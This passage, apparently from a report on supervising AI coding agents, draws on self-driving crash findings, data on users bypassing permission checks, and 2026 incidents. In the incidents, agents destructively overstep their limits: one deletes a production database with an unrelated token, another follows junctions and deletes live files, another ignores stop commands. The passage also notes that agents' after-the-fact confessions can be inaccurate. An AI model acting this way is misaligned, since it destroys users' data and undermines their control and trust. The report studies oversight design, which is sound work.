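Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of Herzberg's earlier movements, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms, and they relied on the operator to handle real emergencies.

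The alert gave the operator a time budget of 0.2 seconds, less than a tenth of the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. That was too late to help even a fully attentive driver, so the operator would have had to notice Herzberg without the car's help.

Street lights lit the road, and nothing blocked the operator's view during the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

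Nineteen minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control three seconds after the car alerted her that its automation was disengaging. This showed that she could respond to an alert, but the fatal situation required her to notice a hazard before the car alerted her. A manager who judged her readiness by the earlier response would have thought her a good safety driver.

Uber originally put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, and the other used a laptop to record unusual events. In autumn 2017, after a new tablet made recording simpler, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more test cars. Other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two safety drivers, according to Fortune (2019).

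The NTSB found that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and took away a safeguard. A second operator might not have seen Herzberg in time, since that person also had a screen to look at. But they would have seen the driver looking at her phone from the next seat, and could have objected or reported it.

Uber already had evidence that its operator wasn't watching. A camera recorded her face on every trip, but managers seldom looked at the videos unless someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode and had received a reward for her performance in late 2017.

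The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency. These findings put much of the responsibility on Uber, which had arranged the work, even though the operator had broken a clear rule.

The Volvo's standard automatic emergency braking might have done better than the operator, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate the benefit.

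After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system. When the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who examined the video. Uber limited each driver to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay from its own software.

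### Tesla's drivers and the move to robotaxis

Uber employed its operators and could have replaced them or changed their shifts. Tesla sells cars with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, to the public, so it has to rely on software to keep drivers attentive.

In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Autopilot after several Teslas had hit emergency vehicles parked at the scene of earlier incidents. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more alerts and controls to keep drivers engaged.

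NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. It concluded that Tesla's method of keeping drivers engaged was too weak for a system they could use so freely. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because some cars had crashed after receiving the update. It was also concerned that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

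These findings show that a regulator may hold a company responsible for driver inattention it could have foreseen, even when the company has told drivers to pay attention. They don't establish that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, which would require comparing crash rates on similar roads.

Robotaxi companies have followed Google in removing the driver's duty to take over. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has offered the public rides with nobody in the driver's seat since 2020. In January 2026, Tesla began running some of its Austin robotaxis without a safety monitor in the car. Remote staff can help a stuck robotaxi, but a driverless car has to reach a minimal risk condition even if nobody responds.

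### An agent can often wait

The main difference between a car and an agent is that an agent can often stop without moving closer to harm. A car at 120 km/h covers 33 metres every second while the driver looks up. If an agent asks at 1 a.m. for permission to delete a database table, and waits, the table will still be there at 8 a.m. The company loses seven hours of work, but the supervisor's takeover time doesn't affect safety.

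This advantage depends on what the software does with an unanswered question. A Level 3 car gives its user a limited time to respond, then falls back to a controlled stop. The Claude Code feature also had a time limit, but after 60 seconds it chose an answer for the user. An agent that continues on a guess may make the mistake its question was meant to prevent.

Some work is also unsafe to pause. Suppose an agent is moving an online shop to new servers and stops when half of the orders are on each system. Customers may be unable to buy anything, and staff may ship some orders twice. Like a car stopped in a traffic lane, the paused agent may be causing more trouble every minute. Whether a pause is a safe state depends on the task and when the agent stops.

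An agent also can't pause for a problem that neither it nor any other software has recognized. Uber's car tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds before it recognized an emergency. The agent that mistook an online shop's orders table for test data would have had no reason to pause. A rule requiring approval for every deletion would make the agent ask anyway, but it would catch the mistake only if the person answering recognized the table.

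### A supervisor has more to catch up on

The times measured in driving research don't apply to agents. A distracted driver is usually still awake, in the driver's seat and able to look up at the road. An agent's supervisor may be asleep in another building and have to wake up, find a laptop and log in before reading anything. Doing all of that in just under 20 seconds, the slowest study average, would be exceptionally fast.

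An agent's supervisor also needs to know more about what happened earlier than a driver does. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters, such as the lane, the nearby cars and the obstacle ahead. How the car behaved an hour ago seldom affects what to do next. With an agent, the current screen may look normal even though the agent made an error much earlier, as with the copied invoices in Hossain and colleagues' example.

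Suppose an agent has worked for six hours and made 900 tool calls. Reading the log at five seconds per call would take 75 minutes, without checking any of them. A summary would be quicker to read, but if the same agent writes it, it may repeat a mistaken assumption from the work.

Drivers also have the advantage of already knowing how to drive. Everyone in Merat and colleagues' experiment had more than ten years of practice. But someone may give an agent a task because they can't do it themselves, as when a shop owner has an agent maintain the shop's database. The owner can stop the agent but may not be able to finish or repair its work, so taking over may mean finding someone else who can.

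These differences matter most when the agent can't wait. Suppose an agent notices at 3 a.m. that a server will run out of storage in 45 minutes, and it calls the engineer on duty. The company's engineers take 20 minutes on average to respond and understand the problem, but one call in ten takes more than an hour. Fixing the problem takes another 10 minutes. These numbers are invented, but as in the driving research, some responses take much longer than the average. An engineer who responds in the average time finishes with 15 minutes to spare, but in at least one call in ten, the server runs out of storage before the engineer can fix it.

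If the agent called at 2 a.m. instead, the engineer would have 105 minutes, enough for many of the slow responses. But an earlier warning is more likely to be unnecessary. For example, a routine clean-up at 2:30 might have freed the space. Engineers woken by several such calls may start to ignore them, as drivers may ignore a request that comes too early. The upside-down U could therefore apply to on-call supervision too, though over minutes or hours instead of seconds. If the agent can wait for an answer, the main drawback of a long time budget is delay.

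### Which findings carry over

The delay between responding and being in control probably matters more for agents than for cars. Drivers who had begun to steer still needed about half a minute to steady the car. A supervisor can press "approve" within three seconds of opening a laptop, long before they could understand six hours of the agent's work. An organization that measures only how quickly people answer prompts may reward them for deciding before they understand. A better measure would be the time until the supervisor can explain what the agent has done and what it will do next.

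Predictable handovers are also worth trying. An agent could bring its open questions to the supervisor at 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., and leave work that might need a decision until one of those times. The Leeds evidence is only suggestive, because attention and predictability changed together. But the arrangement has little downside when the work can wait, and nobody has to make a difficult judgement moments after waking.

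The effect of the road situation suggests that the state of an agent's work at handover could matter as much as the supervisor's alertness. If the agent finishes its current step, saves a copy of the data and lists the unfinished changes, its supervisor faces a situation more like a static obstacle than a moving pedestrian. Driving experiments can't show how much time this would save, because a car can't clear the road before it asks the driver to take over.

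SAE International also allows for Level 4 cars that prevent a passenger from taking over during a failure, because a sudden intervention can cause a crash. Some software tasks carry a similar risk. An engineer woken by a fault could do more damage than the fault by stopping a data transfer at the wrong moment. For such tasks, the stop control should bring the agent to the next safe stopping point, but an immediate halt should also be available for when continuing would be worse than stopping abruptly.

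Uber's failure to use its recordings is the most direct warning for companies that run agents. Many of these companies keep a complete log of what an agent does, and they could also record how long supervisors spend on each approval. These records don't protect anyone if managers open them only after a complaint. If Uber had regularly checked a small random sample of its recordings, it would have had a good chance of catching an operator who looked down for a third of her driving time, provided she did so on other trips too. Companies could catch a supervisor who approves every request within two seconds the same way.

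## How do organizations move from attended to unattended use?

Uber removed the second operator from its test cars because one person could now handle the record-keeping, but it also lost the only witness to what the driver was doing. Organizations that use AI agents can similarly change how they work to save time and lose a check that depended on the old way of working, which nobody may have thought of as a safeguard.

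### Seven steps

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to update its prices from files that suppliers send. Over a few months, the developer in charge might go through these steps.

| Step | What the developer still does | Check that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Reads and answers every prompt | None yet |
| Allow classes of action | Answers prompts for everything else | Judging the particular command |
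| Auto-approve while watching | Follows the work and interrupts | The pause before each action |
| Work on something else meanwhile | Looks in now and then | Noticing a mistake as it happens |
| Run overnight | Reads the results in the morning | Answering questions and correcting a wrong turn early |
| Start runs from a schedule or event | Reads the results when they arrive | Deciding whether the job should run today |
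| Use the output unread | Nothing, unless someone complains | Catching errors before they have effects, and learning how often they occur |

Tired of repeatedly approving the price script, the developer writes a rule that allows all Python commands. They have only that script in mind, but they have stopped judging individual Python commands, and the rule also allows a program that deletes the price table.

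With auto-approve on, the agent no longer stops to wait for the developer's approval. It continues unless the developer interrupts in time, which is harder while they are answering email and impossible while they are asleep. In an overnight run, a wrong first step can also spoil all the work that follows.

A developer who starts the job by hand each evening also decides whether to run it. Scheduling removes that check, which is easy to overlook. If a supplier has warned that tomorrow's file will list prices in euros instead of dollars, the developer can hold off, but a scheduled job will run anyway. Finally, the shop lets new prices go live before anyone has looked at them. After that, it can no longer tell how often the agent is wrong, so it has no grounds for deciding to go back a step.

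A developer's agent runs are attended while the developer watches, intermittently supervised once the developer does other work, and unattended from the first overnight run. Many organizations skip steps. A company that buys a customer-service agent triggered by incoming email starts near the bottom of the table. The Japanese internet company Rakuten deployed agents in product, sales, marketing and finance within a week, according to Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*.

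Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expects organizations to drop human approval wherever machines work much faster than people. If software repairs a flaw in seconds, human approval is a bottleneck, "and it will be removed as one". He bases this on older research about automation and on the speed of security software, not on a count of organizations that have dropped approval.

### How far users have gone

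The best figures cover the early steps and come from Claude Code. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time.

Growing trust may not explain all of that rise. The study included only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it was published had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Claude Code's default at the time also required approval for each action, so users who preferred auto-approve had to turn it on, which could add to the rise even if their trust hadn't changed.

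Settings data from June 2026 show how people cut down on prompts without turning them all off. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, the text commands that run programs and manage files. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. If these two figures are shares of all users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one that lets the agent run almost anything.

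Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure counts users who clicked once together with those who turned off the checks entirely, so it doesn't show how many did each. A clearer measure is the 25% of interactive sessions that began with permission checks bypassed.

There is less evidence about the later steps, because all of these figures come from interactive sessions. Anthropic's model detected signs of human involvement in 73% of the February study's sample of tool calls from customers' own agents. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, where approving every step is least practical. The model sometimes detected human involvement when there was none, but it was nearly always right when it detected none, so at least about a quarter of the calls apparently had no person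 involved. Some of these calls may have been tests, and people may have reviewed the results later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

Most accounts of overnight use come from companies. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, leave research agents running overnight and review the proposed code changes in the morning. None of these sources measures how often organizations use an agent's output without reading it.

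Even attended use now takes a lot of time. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic found that people spent an average of 20 hours a week using Claude Code. If the agent is working for much of that time, a user who watched everything it did would have little of the week left for anything else.

### When the default changes

A vendor can also move its customers from one step to another by changing the default. In March 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on three plans. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the default on every plan and cloud provider for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. That version was out by September 28, the date of Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared*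 (2026).

On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This extended the change beyond the coding tool. The June settings data predate all of these changes, so they don't show how people behave under the new default.

A customer who never opened the settings has therefore gone from approving each action to relying on an automated reviewer. Claude Code shows a notice the first time, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode. But the notice goes to whoever opens the session, who may not be responsible for the company's risks. The company's written procedures may still describe a human approval step that staff no longer carry out.

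Claude Code also offers auto mode at a moment when people are likely to accept it. In Manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can include an option that approves the command and switches the whole session to auto mode. Someone who only wants to get past one prompt can end up turning off all the routine prompts that would have followed.

For some users, though, the new default is stricter than what they had. Someone who used to bypass every check gains a reviewer by accepting auto mode. Auto mode also suspends allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as the rule for all Python commands, until the user switches to another mode. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks.

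### Why repeated approval need not mean trust

*Let the Agent Do It?*, the October 2026 study of software practitioners, gives some of the reasons people stop checking. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could select several statements.

| Survey response | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
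| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve them by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Refuse blanket permission and want to be asked each time | 22.4% |
| Watch less closely once the agent has proved reliable | 31.8% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |

These volunteers were describing themselves, and people tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share who have become less careful is probably higher than a third.

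In the interviews, practitioners gave different reasons for approving agents' requests with little scrutiny. One worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would let the agent generate the code, then test and ship it without reading any of it. A third complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool. Others paid less attention because they were working in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a mistake could do little damage.

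Only some of these people trust the agent. The person with the deadline might refuse the same command on a quiet day, and the person in the sandbox might refuse it on a live server. The researchers therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. The risk is greatest for software that learns from past approvals which requests to stop showing, because approvals given during one hurried week could lead it to hide similar requests permanently.

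The answers also show that people adjust their checking to the risk. About 70% oversee an agent more closely when the work is important or risky, and 76.6% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Half set limits before the agent starts. But time pressure can override this, as it did for the interviewee with the deadline, and important work often comes with deadlines.

### Normalization of deviance

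The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance to explain the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gradual process in which people repeatedly break a safety norm without disaster and come to regard the practice as normal.

*Challenger*'s booster rockets had rubber O-rings that kept hot gas from escaping. Engineers had recorded damage to them after earlier flights, but each time a shuttle returned safely, the organization took this as a sign that the damage was acceptable. Pressure to launch on schedule gradually reversed the burden of proof, so that people who wanted a delay had to show that a launch was unsafe. On the night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the O-rings could fail in the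 cold. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch were experienced and sincerely believed it was safe, unlike the managers in the usual story, who knowingly gamble with safety. Their organization had kept giving them reasons to believe the launch was safe.

Part of this applies well to the use of agents. Practitioners who watch less after several good results are reasoning much as NASA did, though the stakes are usually far lower. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to AI in a December 2025 essay. Willison (2025) connected it to his own worry about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads. He wondered whether anyone would care without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm.

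Barkett and colleagues add that where a technology has no mature safety standard, common practice becomes the standard. Anthropic's tests before it changed the default show the difficulty of relying on common practice. The company tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Auto mode did far better, but many of those users had stopped reading the prompts, so beating them doesn't show that a safeguard is good enough for a particular job.

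In other respects, the idea fits poorly. Deviance requires a norm, and many organizations have never specified who must watch an agent or when. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" is using the product as designed. The term applies better to a company whose policy requires human approval but whose staff have all written rules that bypass it.

NASA's engineers also had damaged seals to examine. An agent's user may have no such warning, because a harmful command approved by mistake can look like every other command in the log. The shop in the earlier example could drift far toward unattended use without anyone having to explain away a warning sign.

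The evidence is also limited. Barkett and colleagues examine *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and they acknowledge that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The pattern therefore looks common, and if it is, many organizations that relax their rules may never have a serious accident.

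### Drift under cost and workload

In his 1997 paper *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a kind of drift that can happen without anyone breaking a rule. He pictured work as happening inside three boundaries. Past the first, the organization spends too much and fails financially; past the second, people have more work than they can bear; and past the third, accidents happen.

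Managers push work away from financial failure, and staff look for easier ways to do it. Both pressures move the work towards the boundary where accidents happen. People notice costs and effort every day, but they may discover the safety boundary only by crossing it. Rasmussen added that several layers of protection can hide this movement, because weakening one layer has no visible effect while the others hold.

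This fits the early steps better than Vaughan's account. A prompt takes time and effort whenever it appears, but its benefit rarely shows up. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which gives managers a reason to want the change too. Auto mode may not have caused the whole increase, since those users may differ from others. But managers can see the output, unlike the accidents that prompts prevented.

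The tools can also make the riskier choice easier. In March 2026, Anthropic described two ways for users to avoid constant prompts. They could set up a sandbox, which is safe but needs new configuration for each added capability, or turn off the prompts with a single command-line option, which is unsafe in most situations. Many users turned off the prompts, as Rasmussen would have expected busy people to do.

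A developer may stop reading the agent's approval prompts because a colleague will review the code. The colleague may skim the code because it passes its tests, which the agent may have written. Each person's choice is reasonable if the other checks work, but nobody is responsible for making sure they do.

Rasmussen's model is less useful for locating the boundary, which can move when the work is done by AI agents. As models improve, the same amount of checking may leave a larger safety margin. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. If so, users might supervise less each month and still be moving away from the boundary.

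Fewer interventions can mean that the agent needs less correction or that people are watching less. We can't tell which from the success rate, because it measures how often the agent completes a task, not how often it does something harmful along the way. Anthropic also used its own model to decide whether a task had succeeded.

### Approving less and monitoring more

Anthropic interprets its findings as a change in how people supervise, rather than a loss of supervision. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. People who approve each action have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which could make better use of their attention. The company therefore advises regulators not to require approval of every action, but to ask whether people are in a position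 to monitor and intervene.

Giving up prompts to watch the work instead is a serious alternative to drift. Prompts catch few dangerous commands, so users lose little protection if they really do watch. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2% of the practitioners surveyed said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary.

But an interruption doesn't show that someone was watching for danger. When Anthropic's model sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, it found that users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in about three turns out of 100. Anthropic notes that they may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

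The study reports rates of auto-approval and interruption at each level of experience, but not how often people interrupt the sessions they auto-approve. Both averages would still rise if users, as they gained experience, supervised some sessions closely and neglected others. The finding also gives no reassurance about overnight or scheduled runs, because only a person who is present can interrupt.

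### Earned autonomy

A broader argument for relaxing approval is that an agent should get more autonomy as it proves reliable. An organization starts with close supervision, measures how the agent performs and drops approval requirements for the kinds of work the agent has shown it can do. This leaves people more attention for the decisions that need it.

Yusuke Kaji, who manages AI for business at Rakuten, began testing Claude models in September 2024. With earlier models, a wrong assumption at the start could waste a run of five hours or more unless someone checked in and caught it. He began leaving whole tasks overnight with Claude Fable 5 because it checked its own work and noticed mistakes before he had to point them out at 2 or 3 a.m. His team measures the share of tasks completed and the cost of each.

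Kaji could say which check he was giving up and what had replaced it. But the replacement was the agent's review of its own work, and Anthropic gives no figures for how many mistakes that review misses. The account is also marketing for the model.

Two months without a bad failure is weak evidence that an agent can safely run unattended. Suppose an agent fails badly on 1% of nights, and each night is independent. It has a 55% chance of getting through its first 60 nights without a bad failure (0.99⁶⁰), and a manager might then decide that it is safe to leave alone. Over the following year, it has a 97% chance of failing badly at least once (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵). To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one night in 1,000, the manager would need about 3,000 consecutive nights without a bad failure, which would take more than eight years.

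An organization can gather evidence faster by testing the agent many times on a copy of its systems. But a clean record means little unless someone was looking for failures. The tests must also resemble the real work. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tried an agent in a test inbox for weeks before giving it her real one. In the real inbox, the agent lost her instruction to ask for confirmation and deleted her email, as Goldman reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026).

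A good record on short tasks can mislead in the same way. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer whom Goldman interviewed, gave the example of an agent that gets 95% of steps right. If one wrong step ruins the job, the agent will complete a 20-step job correctly only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Longer runs therefore need their own evidence. For new models, Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier successful deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and asking for fresh evidence of safety with each more capable generation.

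### Telling a decision from drift

Earned autonomy and drift can look identical from outside, since both lead to fewer prompts and longer runs. An organization can tell them apart by how the change came about and what would reverse it.

| What to look at | Suggests a decision | Suggests drift |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the change | Someone who answers for the risk | Users, one prompt at a time, or a vendor's new default |
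| When it happened | At a planned review | After many prompts or close to a deadline |
| Evidence | Tests on the same kind of work, by people looking for errors | No complaints so far |
| Scope | Looser where the organization can undo mistakes | Equally loose for everything |
| The lost check | Someone identified it and arranged a substitute or accepted the loss | Nobody noticed that it had gone |
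| Later changes | Limits sometimes tighten | Limits only loosen |

Ghanem's proposal for work too fast for approval would meet most of these tests. A person accountable for the system defines in advance which actions it may take alone, and includes only those the organization can reverse within a time it can tolerate. All other actions wait for approval or are unavailable to the system. People audit the permitted actions afterwards.

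The Claude Code settings look more like drift in their scope, because a rule that allows every Python program covers actions that users can't undo as well as those they can. But a developer who wrote such a rule inside a well-isolated sandbox may have made a sensible choice, and the figures don't separate those cases. At Garner Health, administrators clearly made a decision, whether or not it was a good one, when they set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees to standardize how the company develops software. Anthropic's change of default was also a decision, supported by tests, but a customer who hasn't considered what the change means for its own systems has still drifted.

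An experiment could test whether experienced users replace approval with monitoring. Researchers would insert visible but harmless mistakes into auto-approved sessions and record how many users interrupt, and how quickly. Users who are monitoring should stop most of the mistakes within the response window, while users who interrupt mainly because the agent is slow will miss many of them, even if they interrupt often.

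Companies can check their own records for drift by counting how many allow-rules their staff added over the past six months and how many they narrowed or removed. New models, tasks and data should make some old rules unsuitable, so if staff narrowed or removed none, probably nobody has been reviewing them.

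## Would a person watching have prevented the recorded failures?

Real incidents can show whether a person watching would have had time to act. In two of the best-known cases of 2026, the agent did all the damage in under two minutes. For most incidents, nobody has established whether a person was watching.

### PocketOS: nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the database holding its customers' live data. The company's founder, Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

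The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. It tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command, and Railway deleted the volume and the backups inside it without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

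The user watching in the online shop example needed 25 seconds just to notice and understand a deletion. Even a much faster person might not have stopped the command here, because it was running on Railway's servers and could have continued after the person closed the agent's window.

Someone was probably present when the agent deleted the database. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. In ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, an interviewer writes that Crane "watched" the deletion, and Clauday's *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds* places it in the middle of a conversation with the agent. Both accounts are second-hand, and Crane doesn't say where he was. But the quick alert makes this a poor example of what happens when no one is present.

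A watcher's best chance to stop the agent came earlier, while it was searching an unrelated file for a token, though Crane doesn't say how long the search took. He believed the token could only manage domains, so he might have watched the agent find it without concern. An approval prompt showing the command would have included "volumeDelete" and an identification code, but not that the volume held live data. A careful reader could still have refused, since nobody had asked for a deletion.

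The time available to undo the deletion depended on how the agent accessed Railway. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used an older programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately. With the 48-hour delay, even someone who slept through the deletion could have undone it in the morning. Railway has since added the delay to the programming interface.

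More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything newer than a three-month-old backup. Railway eventually recovered the database, and Crane had confirmed this by April 29, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. But the recovery couldn't undo the disruption on Saturday morning, when customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent that day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

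Crane also published the agent's "confession", listing the rules it had broken. Such a confession is weak evidence of what caused the error, because an agent writes it afterwards in answer to a question. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's live database even though he had told it to change nothing. He later told Fortune (2025) that the agent's account of the deletion was wrong and that he should have challenged it.

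### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer described a larger deletion in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. He was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock options data. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that he had told the agent to leave the original working files alone and that ten of the eleven repairs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing changes.

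*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there.

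The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. By the developer's count, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 to the live project. The script also damaged the project's local history, which he might have used to restore the files, and he had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. Nobody has independently confirmed the loss, and it is unknown whether he was watching. The agent's message, quoted in the headline of *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), came only after the script had finished.

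The watching user in the shop example took one minute in total, which would fit within the 103 seconds. But each file could be saved only until the script reached it. If the script deleted live files at a steady pace, stopping it after a minute would have saved about 20,000 of them, but the other 28,000 would already have been deleted.

A watcher would also have had trouble noticing the problem. The developer had asked for a new mirror, so a watcher would have expected thousands of deletions. A script that follows a junction usually lists the files as if they were inside the mirror, so the file paths could have looked right too. The clearest sign would have been the deletion count passing 7,332, after about 14 seconds at the average speed. Only someone who knew the size of the mirror would have recognized it.

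Someone reading the script before it ran would have had a better chance of preventing the failure, but only if they knew about the junctions and how the script would treat them. A limit on where the script could delete files wouldn't have required that knowledge. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that restricts commands this way, but Antipov points out that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on for running Linux programs.

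### A television season

The third case is much harder to judge. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the Swedish edition of the athletic competition show *The Challenge* lost its finished edit in autumn 2026. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

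The two explanations could both be true if TV4 meant that a person had given the agent too much access, but that is a guess. The headline calls the agent unsupervised, but we don't know what its job was, who was nearby, how long the deletion took or when staff discovered it. So we can't tell whether a person watching would have had time to act.

The programme's director blamed a failed backup system. The raw footage survived, so the team could edit the season again, but that meant months of work. A working backup would have saved the edit whether a person or an agent had deleted it.

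### When there was time to step in

In one recorded failure, the user was watching. Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose agent lost its instruction to ask for confirmation, saw it start deleting her inbox. She repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she reached her computer and ended the program there. By then, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes her case in a collection of 695 incidents.

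Yue noticed the deletion, understood what was happening and decided to stop it while it was still under way. The delay came from a stop command that didn't work. Her presence still limited the damage, because the agent might otherwise have kept deleting.

In other cases, a person could have seen the mistake before the action began. *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* includes the command responsible, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, but the last is shorthand for the user's home folder, which holds their documents and settings. Someone who read the whole command could have refused it. Claude Code now prompts the user before deleting an important directory, which covers this kind of mistake.

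A command that runs for a long time may still leave a person watching little time to intervene. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe posted an agent's admission that a command had been running for more than 16 minutes and had deleted the project's source code. The command could have deleted the source code in the first few seconds, then spent the rest of the time deleting less important files or hanging.

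### Failures found only by checking the results

Some failures look normal to a person watching them happen. The agent at Lovable, a service that builds web applications from written requests, wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. A person watching the agent write the check could easily have taken it for ordinary code. Trying to open a private page as an unauthorized user would have revealed the error.

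Wang and colleagues also describe a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers persuaded it to cut prices to zero and give away stock. It also made unsuitable purchases, including a live fish, and the business went broke. Checking the accounts every few days would have caught these problems before the agent lost much money.

The table sorts the main cases by whether a watcher had time to act.

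| Case | Was anyone watching? | Time the harm took | Could people undo it? | Missing limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast: PocketOS database | Probably | 9 seconds | The data, within five days; not the disruption | A token that could only manage domains, or a delay before deletion |
| Too fast to save everything: 48,218 files | Unknown | 103 seconds | Apparently not | A script confined to the mirror |
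| Stoppable: Yue's inbox | Yes | Long enough for her to reach a computer | No, for more than 200 emails | A stop command that worked from her phone |
| Slow: Lovable's access check | Unknown | Continued until someone found the flaw | Not for records already exposed | A test of who could get in |
| Unknown: television season | Unknown | Unknown | Only by editing it again | A working backup |

### What changes with more autonomy

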